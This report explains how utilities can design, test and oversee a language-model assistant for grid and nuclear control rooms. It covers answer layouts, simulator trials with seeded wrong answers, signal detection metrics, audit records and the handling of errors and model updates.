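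Idaho National Laboratory has begun its own experiments with coloured answers. In *Trustworthiness and Trust*, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025) describe plans to measure behaviour, trust and eye movements, and to compare students with laboratory staff, but report no results. They also reviewed 41 papers and grouped the influences on trust into trustworthiness, performance, operator skill and perceived risk. Nobody had yet studied how the risks specific to nuclear plants affect trust in language models. Dreslin and Baweja's evidence likewise comes from other fields. They had not started their own interviews with analysts at national laboratories when they published.

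The label "84 per cent confident" suggests that 84 of 100 such answers are correct, which a utility can claim only after checking it on its own test questions. An operator can act on a note such as "Four of five runs agree; Northfield data missing". Reading such a note takes five to ten seconds, so answers without a known problem should leave it out.

### Explanations and forced decisions

An explanation helps only if it makes errors easier to see. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, tested this with two prediction tasks: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and whether a defendant would reoffend. A conventional AI model recommended an answer and was right in 76 per cent of the income cases and 62 per cent of the reoffending cases. GPT-4 wrote a short analysis of each fact in the case, such as the person's education. Some participants saw these analyses one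 at a time, some saw them all at once, and some saw none.

Neither way of presenting the analyses significantly changed accuracy, overreliance or underreliance among the 284 participants. The instructions to GPT-4 may explain this. Li and colleagues told it to explain how the facts supported the recommendation, but it had no access to the other model's reasoning. It could therefore write a plausible case for a wrong recommendation as easily as for a right one. An operations assistant given a wrong switching plan and told to "explain why this is safe" would have the same weakness.

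The team then built software that chose which analyses to show. To estimate whether the recommendation was right, the software combined it with a prediction of what a person would decide alone. It then selected analyses that pushed the participant towards the answer more likely to be right. When the recommendation was wrong, most of the selected analyses contradicted it. Overreliance fell in both tasks, but the income task was the only one where accuracy rose significantly above that of people who saw no analyses.

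This result supports showing evidence against a recommendation as well as for it, but the method itself is less suited to a control room. Li and colleagues warn that it could also steer people towards bad decisions. If software can estimate whether a switching plan is wrong, it should show the operator that estimate directly. A warning such as "This plan fails if line 3 is still out" takes five seconds to read and gives the operator something specific to check.

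*Cognitive forcing* makes people think before they accept advice, for instance by having them record their own decision before seeing the advice. Li and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that this can reduce overreliance. Nguyen and colleagues recommend it after their drone experiment but did not test it. Their participants did record a decision before and after using the interface, yet the chat group still abandoned most of its correct first judgements when the program was wrong. Recording a decision first may therefore not be enough on its own, but the experiment had no group that skipped this step, so it cannot show whether the step helped.

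Operators may not tolerate forced checks in an emergency. Reading two values and selecting a verdict takes about 15 seconds, which is only 4 per cent of the six minutes available in the earlier example, but five such checks would take more than a fifth. An operator who can already see an overload will also resent having to fill in a form before getting help.

However, switching off forcing in every emergency would remove this safeguard when people may need it most. Li and colleagues cite evidence that time pressure can lead people to follow AI blindly. A study in Dreslin and Baweja's review found that people relied on AI more, but less appropriately, when tasks were complex and uncertain.

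A utility can reduce this conflict by having the assistant always show measurements, limits and procedures, and withhold only its recommendations to switch equipment until the operator has entered a view. For planned switching, a 15-second delay hardly matters. In an emergency, the operator should be able to skip the step without giving a reason. A second operator can still make an independent check without delaying the first.

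### Tasks instead of a chat window

A chat window helps operators only if they know what to ask. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot and colleagues propose a different main display called "hypervision". Operators today receive alarms from many separate applications and have to work out which ones belong together. Hypervision combines the information into tasks on one screen.

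A task shows the problem (such as an overloaded line), its priority and the time left to solve it. It also lists related events, the people involved, the available actions and how well each action is expected to work. When the operator has finished, the task stores the decision. Operators can create tasks, change their order, pause them or share them with colleagues.

Marot and colleagues give the example of an operator who starts monitoring a grid at 7:00. Forecasts show a possible incident in one area at about 9:00, with three corrective actions available. Another incident could happen in a different area at about 8:30, and the only remedy is a preventive action that the operator must start within a couple of minutes. In a chat window, the operator might ask about the first area and learn of the second too late. A task list would show both deadlines at once, but the operator would still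 have to judge whether the forecast is reliable enough to justify acting and how the action would affect the other area.

The display also suits the checks described above because each task has a fixed place for the measurement, its age and its source. An operator can learn where to look, whereas a chat answer may put the hour in a different place each time. Chat handles unexpected questions better, so a utility could offer it inside a task, where the line and the time are already known.

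However, grouping alarms into tasks carries the same danger as condensing them, so fixed rules should create the tasks and the complete alarm list should remain visible. The proposal included no trial, so it does not show that operators find more errors with this design.

### One answer rewritten

Suppose an operator asks whether line 1 will stay within its limit if line 2 trips at 18:00, and the model enters 17:00 by mistake. The forecast flow is 470 MW on each line at 17:00 and 520 MW at 18:00. A typical chat answer would be:

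"Yes, line 1 can comfortably handle the extra power if line 2 trips. It should carry around 940 MW, so there is no cause for concern."

The calculation is correct for 17:00. At 18:00, line 1 would carry 1,040 MW, which is 4 per cent above its limit of 1,000 MW, but nothing in the answer reveals the wrong hour. The following version contains the same error in a form that the operator can find:

| Line on the screen | Content |
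|---|---|
| Case studied | Line 2 out, today **17:00** (change) |
| Result | Line 1: 940 MW; limit 1,000 MW; within limit |
| Flows before the outage | Line 1: 470 MW; line 2: 470 MW; forecast 12 minutes old |
| Source of the limit | Line ratings, current revision (open) |
| Study | Complete; no missing measurements |
| Independent check | Forecast and limits for this case (open control display) |

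The operator can check either answer by adding the two forecast flows and comparing the sum with the limit. With the chat answer, the operator has to open two displays, select the hour and the line, and read three values. With the rewritten answer, the operator reads the case studied and then opens one display that already shows the right line.

| Step | Chat answer | Rewritten answer |
|---|---|---|
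| Opening displays, 7.2 seconds each | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| Selecting the hour and line, 5.3 seconds each | 10.6 | 0 |
| Reading, an assumed 5 seconds per item | 15.0 | 20.0 |
| Deciding | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| **Total** | **46 seconds** | **33 seconds** |

At 50 questions per shift, saving 13 seconds on each check would save about 11 minutes. If reading an item takes ten seconds, the totals become 61 and 53 seconds, and the saving falls to eight seconds per check. The action times come from a simplified simulator and the decision time comes from students, so a utility should measure its own.

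The rewritten answer has a larger advantage for this error, because an operator who notices 17:00 in the first line can reject the answer after about 11 seconds without opening anything. But the shortcut to the control display opens at the hour the model entered, so an operator who skips the first line will find 470 MW on both lines, add them correctly and confirm the wrong answer. The software should therefore leave the hour blank for the operator to enter. This adds 5.3 seconds and brings the full check to about 39 seconds, still seven fewer than with the chat answer.

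## Testing the assistant with operators before use

The rewritten answer about line 1 shows the wrong hour at the top of the screen, but this helps only if operators read it. To find out whether they do, a utility has to show its own operators wrong answers and count how many they accept. It can do this without risk to the grid or plant by testing at a desk first and in the control room last.

| Test | How it works | What it cannot show |
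|---|---|---|
| Expert review | A human factors specialist and an experienced operator compare each screen with written guidelines | How operators behave |
| Usability trial | About five operators work through single tasks, one at a time, and think aloud | The effect of a busy crew |
| Simulator scenarios | Full crews handle normal and emergency situations | Changes in trust over months |
| Shadow running | The assistant runs on live data, but nobody on shift sees its answers | How operators respond to the answers |
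| Limited use | A few trained crews use it for one approved task | Rare errors |

The cheaper tests remove faults that would spoil the more expensive ones. A reviewer can spot a missing unit in minutes, but in a simulator the same fault could confuse 12 crews before anyone corrected it. The reviewer can use the NRC's interface guidelines for the first test, which O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026) updated.

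### The NRC's review model

NUREG-0711, the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, dates from 2012 and does not mention language models, but its method suits them well. NRC staff use it to review how a plant's designers have taken account of the people who will work there. It has 12 elements in four phases:

1. *Planning and analysis* covers past operating experience, the division of work between people and machines, staffing, and the human actions that matter most for safety.
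2. *Design* covers the displays and controls, the procedures and the training.
3. *Verification and validation* covers checks of the finished design, first against task needs and guidelines and then with operators.
4. *Implementation and operation* covers installation and the monitoring of human performance afterwards.

The main test with operators is integrated system validation, in which crews use the equipment, software and procedures together, usually in a simulator. The NRC expects it for changes that may alter operators' tasks, make them more demanding or interfere with other displays. A minor change may not need it. An assistant that finds documents for maintenance planners probably would not need this test, but one that recommends valve or switching operations would.

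Several of the model's rules are meant to prevent flattering results. Nobody who helped design the system may belong to the validation team. The participants should be the kind of people who will use the system, such as licensed operators rather than trainers or engineers, and the company should not pick its best crews. The scenarios should include heavy workloads, failed displays and situations designed to cause human errors, so that the team can see whether crews recover. They should not consist mainly of textbook accidents or events that are likely to end well.

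Plants already run similar tests for other control-room changes. Idaho National Laboratory's *Limerick Safety-Related Instrumentation and Control Upgrade Human Factors Engineering Preliminary Validation Report* covers a week of trials in the laboratory's simulator in February 2023 for a control upgrade at the Limerick nuclear plant. The laboratory also plans a formal validation of a digital procedure system early in the 2027 fiscal year. It will be in a simulator, not the actual control room, according to *Digital Procedure Systems for Nuclear Reactors* (Ulrich, Folk and colleagues, 2026).

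### GAINE

A newer framework from the same laboratory deals with language models directly. Boring, Spielman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, divide a model's life into four phases: preparing the data, developing the model, deploying it as a usable system and monitoring it. In each phase they distinguish three types of evaluation. Verification asks whether the developers built the system correctly, validation asks whether it works as intended, and benchmarking compares it with something else. For a control-room assistant, the 12 combinations might lead to these questions:

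| | Data | Development | Deployment | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Is every procedure the current revision? | Does the model follow its specification? | Does the software block tools that are not on the list? | Does it still block them after an update? |
| Validation | Do the test questions resemble operators' questions? | Does the model answer them correctly? | Do crews work safely with it? | Do they still do so a year later? |
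| Benchmarking | Are the documents as complete as those in the old system? | Is this model better than the previous one? | Do crews do better than without it? | Have results drifted since launch? |

Each combination has an automated method and a human one. Boring and colleagues consider human evaluators essential where no objective measure of correctness exists, where the output will support safety-critical work, and where the model takes over a task that people used to do. People are also needed to catch "invisible failures", in which the model lacks the relevant knowledge but still produces a plausible answer, and to investigate faults that appear only in certain situations. A utility does not have to run all 24 evaluations for every tool, and a small update to a proven system may need only a few.

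From the laboratory's own tests of small nuclear language models, Boring and colleagues report that a system can do well on standard automated measures and still show shortcomings when people use it, though they give no figures. Their framework helps a utility choose the kind of evaluation but does not yet specify the method or a passing score. It also concentrates on people as judges of the model's output and leaves detailed guidance on usability for later. The NRC's model is more useful for designing a test of the operators and the assistant together.

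### A simulator study with 12 crews

Suppose a large grid operator wants to test an assistant that answers questions about procedures, line limits and outage studies. It recruits 12 crews of three operators for the main study and one more crew for a pilot. The pilot crew should not take part in the main study, because it has already seen the scenarios. Before the study, all crews practise with the assistant on scenarios that are not in the test until their performance stops improving.

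Each crew works through two normal periods of two hours and three emergencies of 40 minutes, a total of

2 × 120 + 3 × 40 = 360 minutes, or six hours,

spread over two days. Each crew has the assistant in one of the normal periods, and the team alternates which one. In the emergencies, the crew has the assistant throughout, does without it, or loses it after ten minutes.

| Crews | Emergency A | Emergency B | Emergency C |
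|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | With assistant | Without | Lost after 10 minutes |
| 5 to 8 | Without | Lost after 10 minutes | With assistant |
| 9 to 12 | Lost after 10 minutes | With assistant | Without |

Four crews face each emergency in each condition, so an easy scenario cannot make the assistant seem better than it is. The team also varies the order, because crews improve with practice and tire towards the end. The NRC advises against assigning scenarios at random when there are only a few crews, since chance could easily give one condition most of the easy scenarios.

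In the third condition, the assistant stops in the middle of a switching sequence. The crew then has to work out which steps are complete, which some participants at Halden also found difficult. The team compares how these crews handle the rest of the emergency with how crews that never had the assistant handle the same period. If the crews that lost the assistant are slower, they had probably come to depend on it to keep track of the steps.

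### Seeding the wrong answers

The team plants five wrong answers, or seeded errors, in each crew's sessions, based on the assistant's mistakes on the utility's test questions.

| Seeded error | What the crew reads | Where it can find the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong hour | "Line 1: 940 MW, within limit", calculated for 17:00 instead of 18:00 | Forecast for 18:00 |
| Superseded limit | "Limit: 1,000 MW", after engineers lowered it to 900 MW | Current line ratings |
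| Omitted caution | Switching steps without "transformer 2 must be in service" | Full procedure |
| Incomplete study | "No overloads found", after the solver failed on 300 of 9,000 cases | Solver's log |
| False warning | "Line 1 would be overloaded", when it would not | Contingency display |

The crew meets two of these errors in the normal period, two in the emergency with the assistant, and one before the assistant stops. The team rotates the errors so that each kind appears in both calm and busy conditions. The simulator must include an independent source that would reveal each error, because otherwise the crew could catch it only by luck.

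Operators choose what to ask the assistant, so each scenario needs to give them a reason to ask the question it will answer wrongly. For instance, a researcher playing an operator in a neighbouring control room can phone and ask whether line 1 will cope at 18:00 if line 2 trips. If the crew answers from its ordinary displays, it never sees the wrong answer, and the researchers should record that the question was not asked rather than that the error was caught. An error counts as caught only if someone rejects or corrects the answer before the crew acts on it or passes it on.

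A scripted colleague can make the results easier to compare. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, describes NRC simulator research in which a member of the research team played the senior operator to keep crews from taking too many different paths. This is useful in early trials, but the utility should test its real crews in the final study because a real supervisor might notice the error.

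### Measuring time, errors, workload and awareness

The team measures how long each crew takes to clear an overload and counts all the crew's errors, including those unrelated to the assistant. An assistant that prevents ten ordinary mistakes and causes one may be worth having, depending on how serious that mistake is.

For workload, the usual questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, which has six scales from 0 to 100. *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* (2025) used an unweighted version with real reactor operators in a simulator:

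workload = (mental demand + physical demand + time pressure + effort + (100 − performance) + frustration) ÷ 6.

An operator who rates the six workload items at 70, 10, 60, 55, 80 and 25 has an average workload score of 300 ÷ 6 = 50. Watkins and colleagues found that brain and heart measurements sometimes picked up differences that the questionnaires missed. They also found that more automation did not consistently reduce workload, so a utility should not assume that its assistant will reduce it.

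Situation awareness is harder to measure. *Human and Technology Integration Evaluation of Advanced Automation and Data Visualization* (Kovesdi, Mohon and Wilhite, 2023) includes a questionnaire on which operators rate their own awareness, but an operator who does not know that a line is out may still give a high rating. Asking operators about the grid itself avoids this problem. In training sessions with four utilities at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a trainer asked operators what had changed, what state the grid was in and what would happen next, then rated their answers from 1 to 5. Fallon (2026) reports in *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* that these scores alone did not capture all of the operators' thinking, because the operators moved quickly from understanding a problem to planning a response.

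Fallon's team therefore plans to record which displays operators open after an event and compare them with an ideal sequence. Suppose the ideal sequence is alarm list, network diagram, contingency display and line ratings, and the operator opens the alarm list, contingency display, network diagram and weather map. Three displays match, one is extra and one is missing, so

content accuracy = 3 ÷ (3 + 1 + 1) = 60 per cent.

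Order accuracy is the length of the longest run of shared displays in the right order, ignoring gaps, divided by the number of shared displays. Here it is 2 ÷ 3, or 67 per cent. The missing display matters more than either score, because an operator who never opens the line ratings cannot discover that the assistant has quoted an old limit. Opening a display does not prove that the operator read it.

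### Separating good judgement from general suspicion

Test results need to report both overreliance and underreliance. A crew that rejects every answer will catch every seeded error but get no benefit from the assistant. Signal detection theory, a method for studying decisions under uncertainty, measures how well people distinguish right answers from wrong ones separately from their general tendency to accept or reject answers. *Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* (2025), another paper from Idaho National Laboratory, proposes using the method for language models in nuclear power.

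Let H be the share of correct answers that operators accept and F the share of wrong answers that they accept. Then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0; z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.40) is −0.253. The value d' measures how well operators tell correct answers from wrong ones, and is 0 if they accept both equally often. A negative c means they lean towards accepting answers.

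In the study, each crew might receive 40 answers, of which 35 are correct. The 12 crews together then see 420 correct answers and 60 wrong ones. If they accept 399 of the correct answers and 24 of the wrong ones, H is 0.95 and F is 0.40, so

d' = 1.645 + 0.253 ≈ 1.90

c = −½(1.645 − 0.253) ≈ −0.70.

These operators can tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well but lean towards accepting both. The table compares this result with two hypothetical attempts to improve it.

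| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 95% | 40% | 1.90 | −0.70 |
| After a stern warning about errors | 80% | 15% | 1.88 | 0.10 |
| After a better answer layout | 95% | 15% | 2.68 | −0.30 |

The warning made operators more suspicious of the assistant's answers but hardly changed d', their ability to tell wrong answers from correct ones. They caught as many wrong answers with the warning as with the new layout, but they also rejected more correct ones. On a shift with 49 correct answers and one wrong one, the warning would lead them to reject about seven more correct answers and raise their chance of catching the wrong one by only 25 percentage points.

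More suspicion may still be worth the trouble when a mistake would be severe. Under the theory's assumptions, the best value of c is

c = ln[(share wrong ÷ share correct) × cost ratio] ÷ d',

where the cost ratio is the cost of accepting a wrong answer divided by the cost of rejecting a correct one. With 2 per cent of answers wrong and equal costs, the best c is about −2.05, which means accepting nearly everything. If accepting a wrong answer costs 100 times as much, the ratio between a severe and a minor error in the earlier scoring, the best c is about 0.38. An operator with a c of −0.70 would then be far too trusting. It is therefore sensible to ask operators to be stricter with switching advice than with document searches.

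The formulas assume that the operator's impressions of how believable the answers are follow two bell curves of equal width, one for correct answers and one for wrong answers. They fail if H or F is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite, so analysts usually adjust the underlying counts slightly. The team should also calculate F separately for each kind of error.

### What a clean record proves

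Suppose instead that the crews catch every seeded error. The 3 ÷ n rule from the question tests applies here too, but an exact version is better for small numbers. If the true catch rate is p, the chance of n independent catches in a row is pⁿ, and the 95 per cent lower bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

p = 0.05^(1/n).

| Errors caught without a miss | 95% lower bound on the catch rate |
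|---|---|
| 12 | 77.9% |
| 30 | 90.5% |
| 60 | 95.1% |
| 299 | 99.0% |

If all 12 crews catch the wrong hour, the true catch rate for that kind of error could still be as low as 78 per cent. To show a rate of at least 99 per cent, the crews would have to catch all of 299 errors. That is almost 25 per crew, and any crew that saw so many in two days would notice that something was odd.

Even the figure for 60 errors is too generous, because they come from only 12 crews. A careful crew tends to catch all five of its errors, so the fifth catch adds less information than the first. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of trials per crew and r is the correlation between them. If r is 0.3, the 60 errors count as only

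60 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.3) ≈ 27,

and the lower bound falls to about 90 per cent. If each crew either catches everything or misses everything, r is 1 and the 60 errors count as 12. Similar errors have the same weakness. Thirty wrong hours on line 1 reveal little about how crews would handle an omitted caution.

### Operators who know they are in a test

Seeded errors can also make operators unusually alert. In this study, one answer in eight is wrong, about six times the 2 per cent error rate in the earlier example. A crew that catches one error may check every later answer. The NRC warns more generally that participants may try to excel because they know someone is watching, or may guess what the testers want and do it.

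The team can reduce this effect but not remove it. As it would in ordinary training, it can tell crews truthfully that the assistant sometimes makes mistakes, without saying how many to expect. It can give them plenty of other work and ask them not to discuss the scenarios with colleagues until everyone has finished. Afterwards, it should explain which errors it planted, so that nobody leaves believing the old limit is current.

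The team can learn most by analysing each crew's first seeded error separately. If eight of 12 crews miss the first error but only two miss the fifth, the later results mostly reflect how crews behave once they are suspicious. The first result is probably closer to how they behave in daily work. Rotating the order of the errors between crews prevents the easiest one from always coming last.

### Running on live data without an audience

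Shadow running tests the assistant under conditions that a simulator may lack, such as late measurements, misspelt names and a storm at shift change. Hospitals have more published experience with it than control rooms do. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, software analysed real X-rays, but radiologists could not see its output. The team later reviewed the results to choose settings and prepare safety documents. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* supports such trials as a step between tests on old data and live use, but notes that methods vary widely and that healthcare has no formal guidance for them.

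Shadow running is harder with a conversational assistant than with X-ray software, because X-rays arrive automatically but someone has to ask the assistant questions. An engineer in another room can listen to the operators' calls and type in the questions that come up. These will differ slightly from what operators would ask if they had the assistant, and will probably include too few casual questions.

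A month of shadow running produces 3,000 answers at 50 questions a shift and two shifts a day. Grading them all at two minutes each takes 100 hours. The utility could instead grade every answer that might lead to a severe error and a random sample of the rest. It should also count answers that arrive too late to be useful. A quiet month provides little evidence of how the assistant performs during storms, so the utility may need to extend the trial or replay data from an earlier storm.

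Shadow running can begin before the simulator study ends because nobody acts on the assistant's answers. The wrong answers found during shadow running are also good material for seeded errors.

### Limited use and growing trust

During limited use, operators see the assistant's answers in real work for the first time. The utility can start with a low-risk task, such as finding procedures for next-day outage requests, and keep the old method available. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) recommends introducing AI systems gradually so that operators have time to learn and build trust. Its example is GridOptions, a tool that offers grid operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines.

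Operators can grade answers as they work. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes a planned assistant at the physics laboratory CERN whose operators would mark each suggestion as correct, partially correct or incorrect. These marks will undercount errors, because an operator who believes a wrong answer will mark it as correct. Someone else has to check a sample of the answers against the sources.

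Trust may also change after the first few weeks. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist human decisions and found that only 51 dealt with changing behaviour. They distinguish between the effects of receiving help for the first time, getting used to it, and losing it after long use. Their mathematics covers fixed algorithms that give a single recommendation, which excludes most language models, but they argue that the same concepts apply.

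They propose starting and stopping the assistance at different times for different people. A utility could use a simpler version in which three crews begin using the assistant in January, three in March and three in May, while three wait. In July, all 12 return to the simulator for new scenarios with new seeded errors. If crews with six months' experience accept more wrong answers than newcomers, their trust has probably grown too fast. One scenario without the assistant would show whether the experienced crews have lost skills. With three crews in each group, the test would reveal only a large difference, but a two-day study would not reveal even that.

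### Fixing the criteria before the test

A team that sees the results first can nearly always find a reason to call them good enough. The NRC therefore expects a criterion for each measure in advance, with a stated basis. The basis can be a requirement, a comparison with an accepted system, a norm drawn from many earlier systems, or expert judgement. Failing a pass/fail criterion blocks acceptance until someone has corrected the problem. Diagnostic measures help to explain what went wrong. For the study above, the criteria might be:

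| Measure | Type | Criterion | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions on a wrong answer that would endanger a field crew or break a limit | Pass/fail | None | Requirement |
| Seeded errors accepted | Pass/fail | At most 2 of 60 | Required catch rate of 80% |
| Time to clear an overload, with the assistant or after losing it | Pass/fail | At most 13 minutes in every run | 15-minute limit, less a margin |
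| Other operator errors | Pass/fail | No more than without the assistant | Comparison |
| Correct answers accepted | Diagnostic | At least 90% | Expert judgement |
| Workload | Diagnostic | At most 10 points higher than without the assistant | Comparison |
| Situation awareness | Diagnostic | At most half a point lower than without the assistant | Comparison |

Under the second criterion, the utility can allow only about two misses because the 60 errors may be equivalent to only 27 independent ones. If all 60 were independent, up to six misses would support the required catch rate of 80 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The 13-minute limit leaves a margin because, according to the NRC, performance may vary more in real use than in a test.

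The crews in the signal detection example accepted 24 wrong answers and would fail the test by a wide margin. The utility should then reject the assistant for this task, or change it and test again. Few companies have another 12 crews, so the second test will probably use the same people with new scenarios and new errors. The utility should report the reuse of crews as a limitation.

Approving the assistant only for normal periods may be a good idea if crews caught nearly every error in them. But with five kinds of error and several conditions, some combination will look safe by chance, so the utility should test the narrower task separately, as a new proposal. It should also set a minimum number of seeded errors that crews must see, for example 50 of the 60. If they see fewer because they hardly used the assistant, the result is inconclusive, even if they accepted none of the errors they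 saw.

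## Running the assistant: training, records, updates and withdrawal

The simulator test shows how a crew works with one version of the assistant, one set of documents and one model of the network. All of these change after launch, and so do the operators' habits. The utility therefore needs a routine for keeping operators in practice, recording what the assistant does, dealing with wrong answers and switching the assistant off.

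### Training operators to expect particular errors

Besides knowing that the assistant makes mistakes, operators should know the worst plausible error for each approved task, any visible sign of it and the independent source that would reveal it. For a question about a line's limit, the worst plausible error is an outdated figure. The visible sign is an old revision number, and operators can catch the error by checking the current ratings on the control display.

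Practice with an aid's failures can work better than a warning alone. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment in which engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. All the students were told that it could fail, but only half of them saw it miss two out of ten faults during training. In the test, 80 per cent of the students who had only heard the warning overlooked the first fault that the aid missed, compared with 18 per cent of those who had also seen it fail in training. By the second missed fault, the groups did about equally well, apparently because the students who had only heard the warning had learned from the first miss.

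The same practice did not help students catch wrong advice. When the aid gave a false diagnosis, 74 per cent of them ordered the wrong repair, with no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, students who practised with false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely for missed faults. An operator who has practised catching wrong limits may therefore be no better at noticing an overload that the assistant left out, so training should include every kind of error the utility has found. If there are eight kinds, a crew could practise all of them in its first course and two in each quarterly drill, repeating each kind once a year.

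About a fifth of the students who followed the false diagnosis had looked at every value they needed to disprove it. Operators can open the right display and still miss the error, so trainers should ask them to say what a value would have to be for the answer to be true.

The experiment involved 23 students with no experience of the job, and the test followed directly after the training. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Even in the more encouraging experiment, almost one in five trained students missed the first fault. Training is still worth having, but a utility should not accept a riskier task just because its operators have taken a course. It should also confine planted wrong answers to the simulator or desk exercises, because somebody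 might act on one in live operation.

### Records that can explain a decision

*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, October 2026) quotes an expert who said that most utilities could not establish afterwards what information an AI system had read, how it had acted and why. This is one person's judgement, not a survey result. A utility can check whether this is true of its own records by picking a random answer from last month and asking someone who was not on shift to reconstruct the decision.

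*New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) describes an order that the state's Public Service Commission issued on 17 September. The order opens an inquiry, though the headline calls it an audit. It gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days, until 16 November, to list every use of AI in their operations. According to the full article in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, they must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted governance frameworks. The regulators' concerns include hallucinations, configuration errors and cyberattacks. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that the reports are due twice a year and must state whether a system uses generative AI or older machine learning.

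The examples in these accounts are mostly outage prediction, inspections and customer service. But the commission's definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it would probably include a control-room assistant. An inventory tells a regulator where a utility uses AI. Finding out what happened on a particular evening takes an audit record like this one:

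| Field | Sample entry | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Time and user | 5 March, 18:10:22, operator 14 | Find the witness and the state of the grid |
| Question | "Can line 1 take 950 MW tonight?" | Repeat the question |
| Versions | Model 3.2, instructions 11, network model of 1 March | Repeat it on the same software |
| Documents read | Line ratings, revision 7, page 4 | Compare with the official register |
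| Last update of document store | 2 March, 23:00 | Detect outdated copies |
| Tools run | Measured flow, line 1: 870 MW at 18:09 | Check the arguments and the age of the data |
| Evidence for each statement | Limit from page 4, flow from the measurement | Trace a wrong figure to its source |
| Answer displayed | "Yes. Line 1: limit 1,000 MW, flow 870 MW" | See exactly what the operator read |
| Sources opened | None | See whether the operator checked |
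| Decision | Accepted, 18:10:41 | Measure the time spent on it |
| Resulting action | 18:18, instruction to raise the flow to 950 MW | Link the answer to the equipment |
| Later events | 18:31, colleague reports a wrong limit | Find related cases |

The row that links each statement to its evidence is easy to leave out. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record what AI agents do, lists such links, human approvals and repair steps among the requirements for a complete record. Without the links, an investigator might know that the assistant read five documents but not which one supplied the figure of 1,000 MW.

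An investigator also needs to know who allowed the assistant to answer such questions. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a record that nobody can alter unnoticed and that links technical events to owners, approvals and waivers. For this entry, the record would show who approved model 3.2 and whether anyone had waived a test.

At 50 questions a shift and two shifts a day, the assistant creates 36,500 entries a year. Nobody will read them all, but software can search them. Mylonas and colleagues used a program to check their rules after every test run, and the same program could check the entries from live use each night.

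Even a complete record shows only what went into the model and what came out. To find out why the model answered as it did, engineers may have to repeat the question, with small changes, on the same version of the model. The utility should therefore keep a copy of each version or, if the vendor hosts the model, agree with the vendor how long each version will stay available.

### From a wrong answer to a closed case

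When someone finds a wrong answer, the utility can follow six steps:

1. Make the grid or plant safe with the ordinary procedures and displays.
2. Tell everyone on shift, and the next shift, which answers not to use.
3. Copy the audit record, the documents and the software settings before anyone repairs them.
4. Search for other answers with the same cause.
5. Correct the source, or restrict the task until somebody has.
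6. Report the case, including to the authorities where the law requires it.

The sample entry comes from an invented case of this kind. On 3 March, engineers lowered the limit of line 1 from 1,000 to 900 MW. The program that copies new documents to the assistant's store each night had stopped working, so on 5 March the assistant still quoted the old limit. At 18:24 that day, the flow passed 900 MW and set off an alarm. The operator assumed that the control display was out of date and let the flow rise to 950 MW, nearly 6 per cent above the true limit.

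At 18:31, a colleague opened the current ratings and found the mistake. The operators followed the overload procedure, took their figures from the control display and brought the line back within its limit at 18:38. They did not ask the assistant for a remedy because nobody yet knew what else it had wrong. The supervisor told both desks to stop using it for line limits and recorded the restriction in the handover log. An engineer then copied the document store, because a repair would have overwritten revision 7, which was evidence.

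The next morning, the engineer searched the audit records for answers given since the change that were based on revision 7, and found 23. Seventeen were about other lines, whose limits were still correct. Of the six about line 1, one was the answer involved in the incident and four concerned flows below 900 MW. The sixth had gone into an outage plan for the following week, and the planners withdrew that plan.

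The engineer then searched by cause, for every document that had changed since the last successful copy on 2 March, and found three more outdated documents. One was a switching procedure with a new caution, and two answers had quoted the old version without it. A search for "line 1" would have missed both answers. Both switching jobs were still to come, so the supervisor could correct them.

The utility restarted the copying program and added a check that compares the store with the official register. If the revision numbers differ, the software now withholds the figure and links to the register. The team added three wordings of the operator's question to the test set and repeated all the questions with traps in the documents. The trainers used the case to discuss why the operator had believed the assistant over the alarm. On 20 March, after the check had found no differences for two weeks,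 the manager responsible for the task lifted the restriction and closed the case.

This depends on operators reporting errors, including errors they acted on. If the operator in this case had expected a reprimand, the wrong answer might have stayed in the outage plan.

### How updates bring old errors back

A better model can still get worse at particular questions. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studies "negative flips", questions that the old version of a model answered correctly and the new one answers wrongly. Suppose the old version gets 180 of a utility's 200 test questions right. The new one corrects 14 errors but makes six new ones, so its score rises to

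180 + 14 − 6 = 188.

The negative flip rate is 6 ÷ 180, or 3.3 per cent. If one of the six flipped answers is "No overloads found" for a failed study, the utility should refuse the update despite the higher score. No universal signal predicts which answers will flip, as the paper's title indicates, so the utility has to repeat the questions. The paper used general tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the rate may differ for an assistant with retrieval and a solver.

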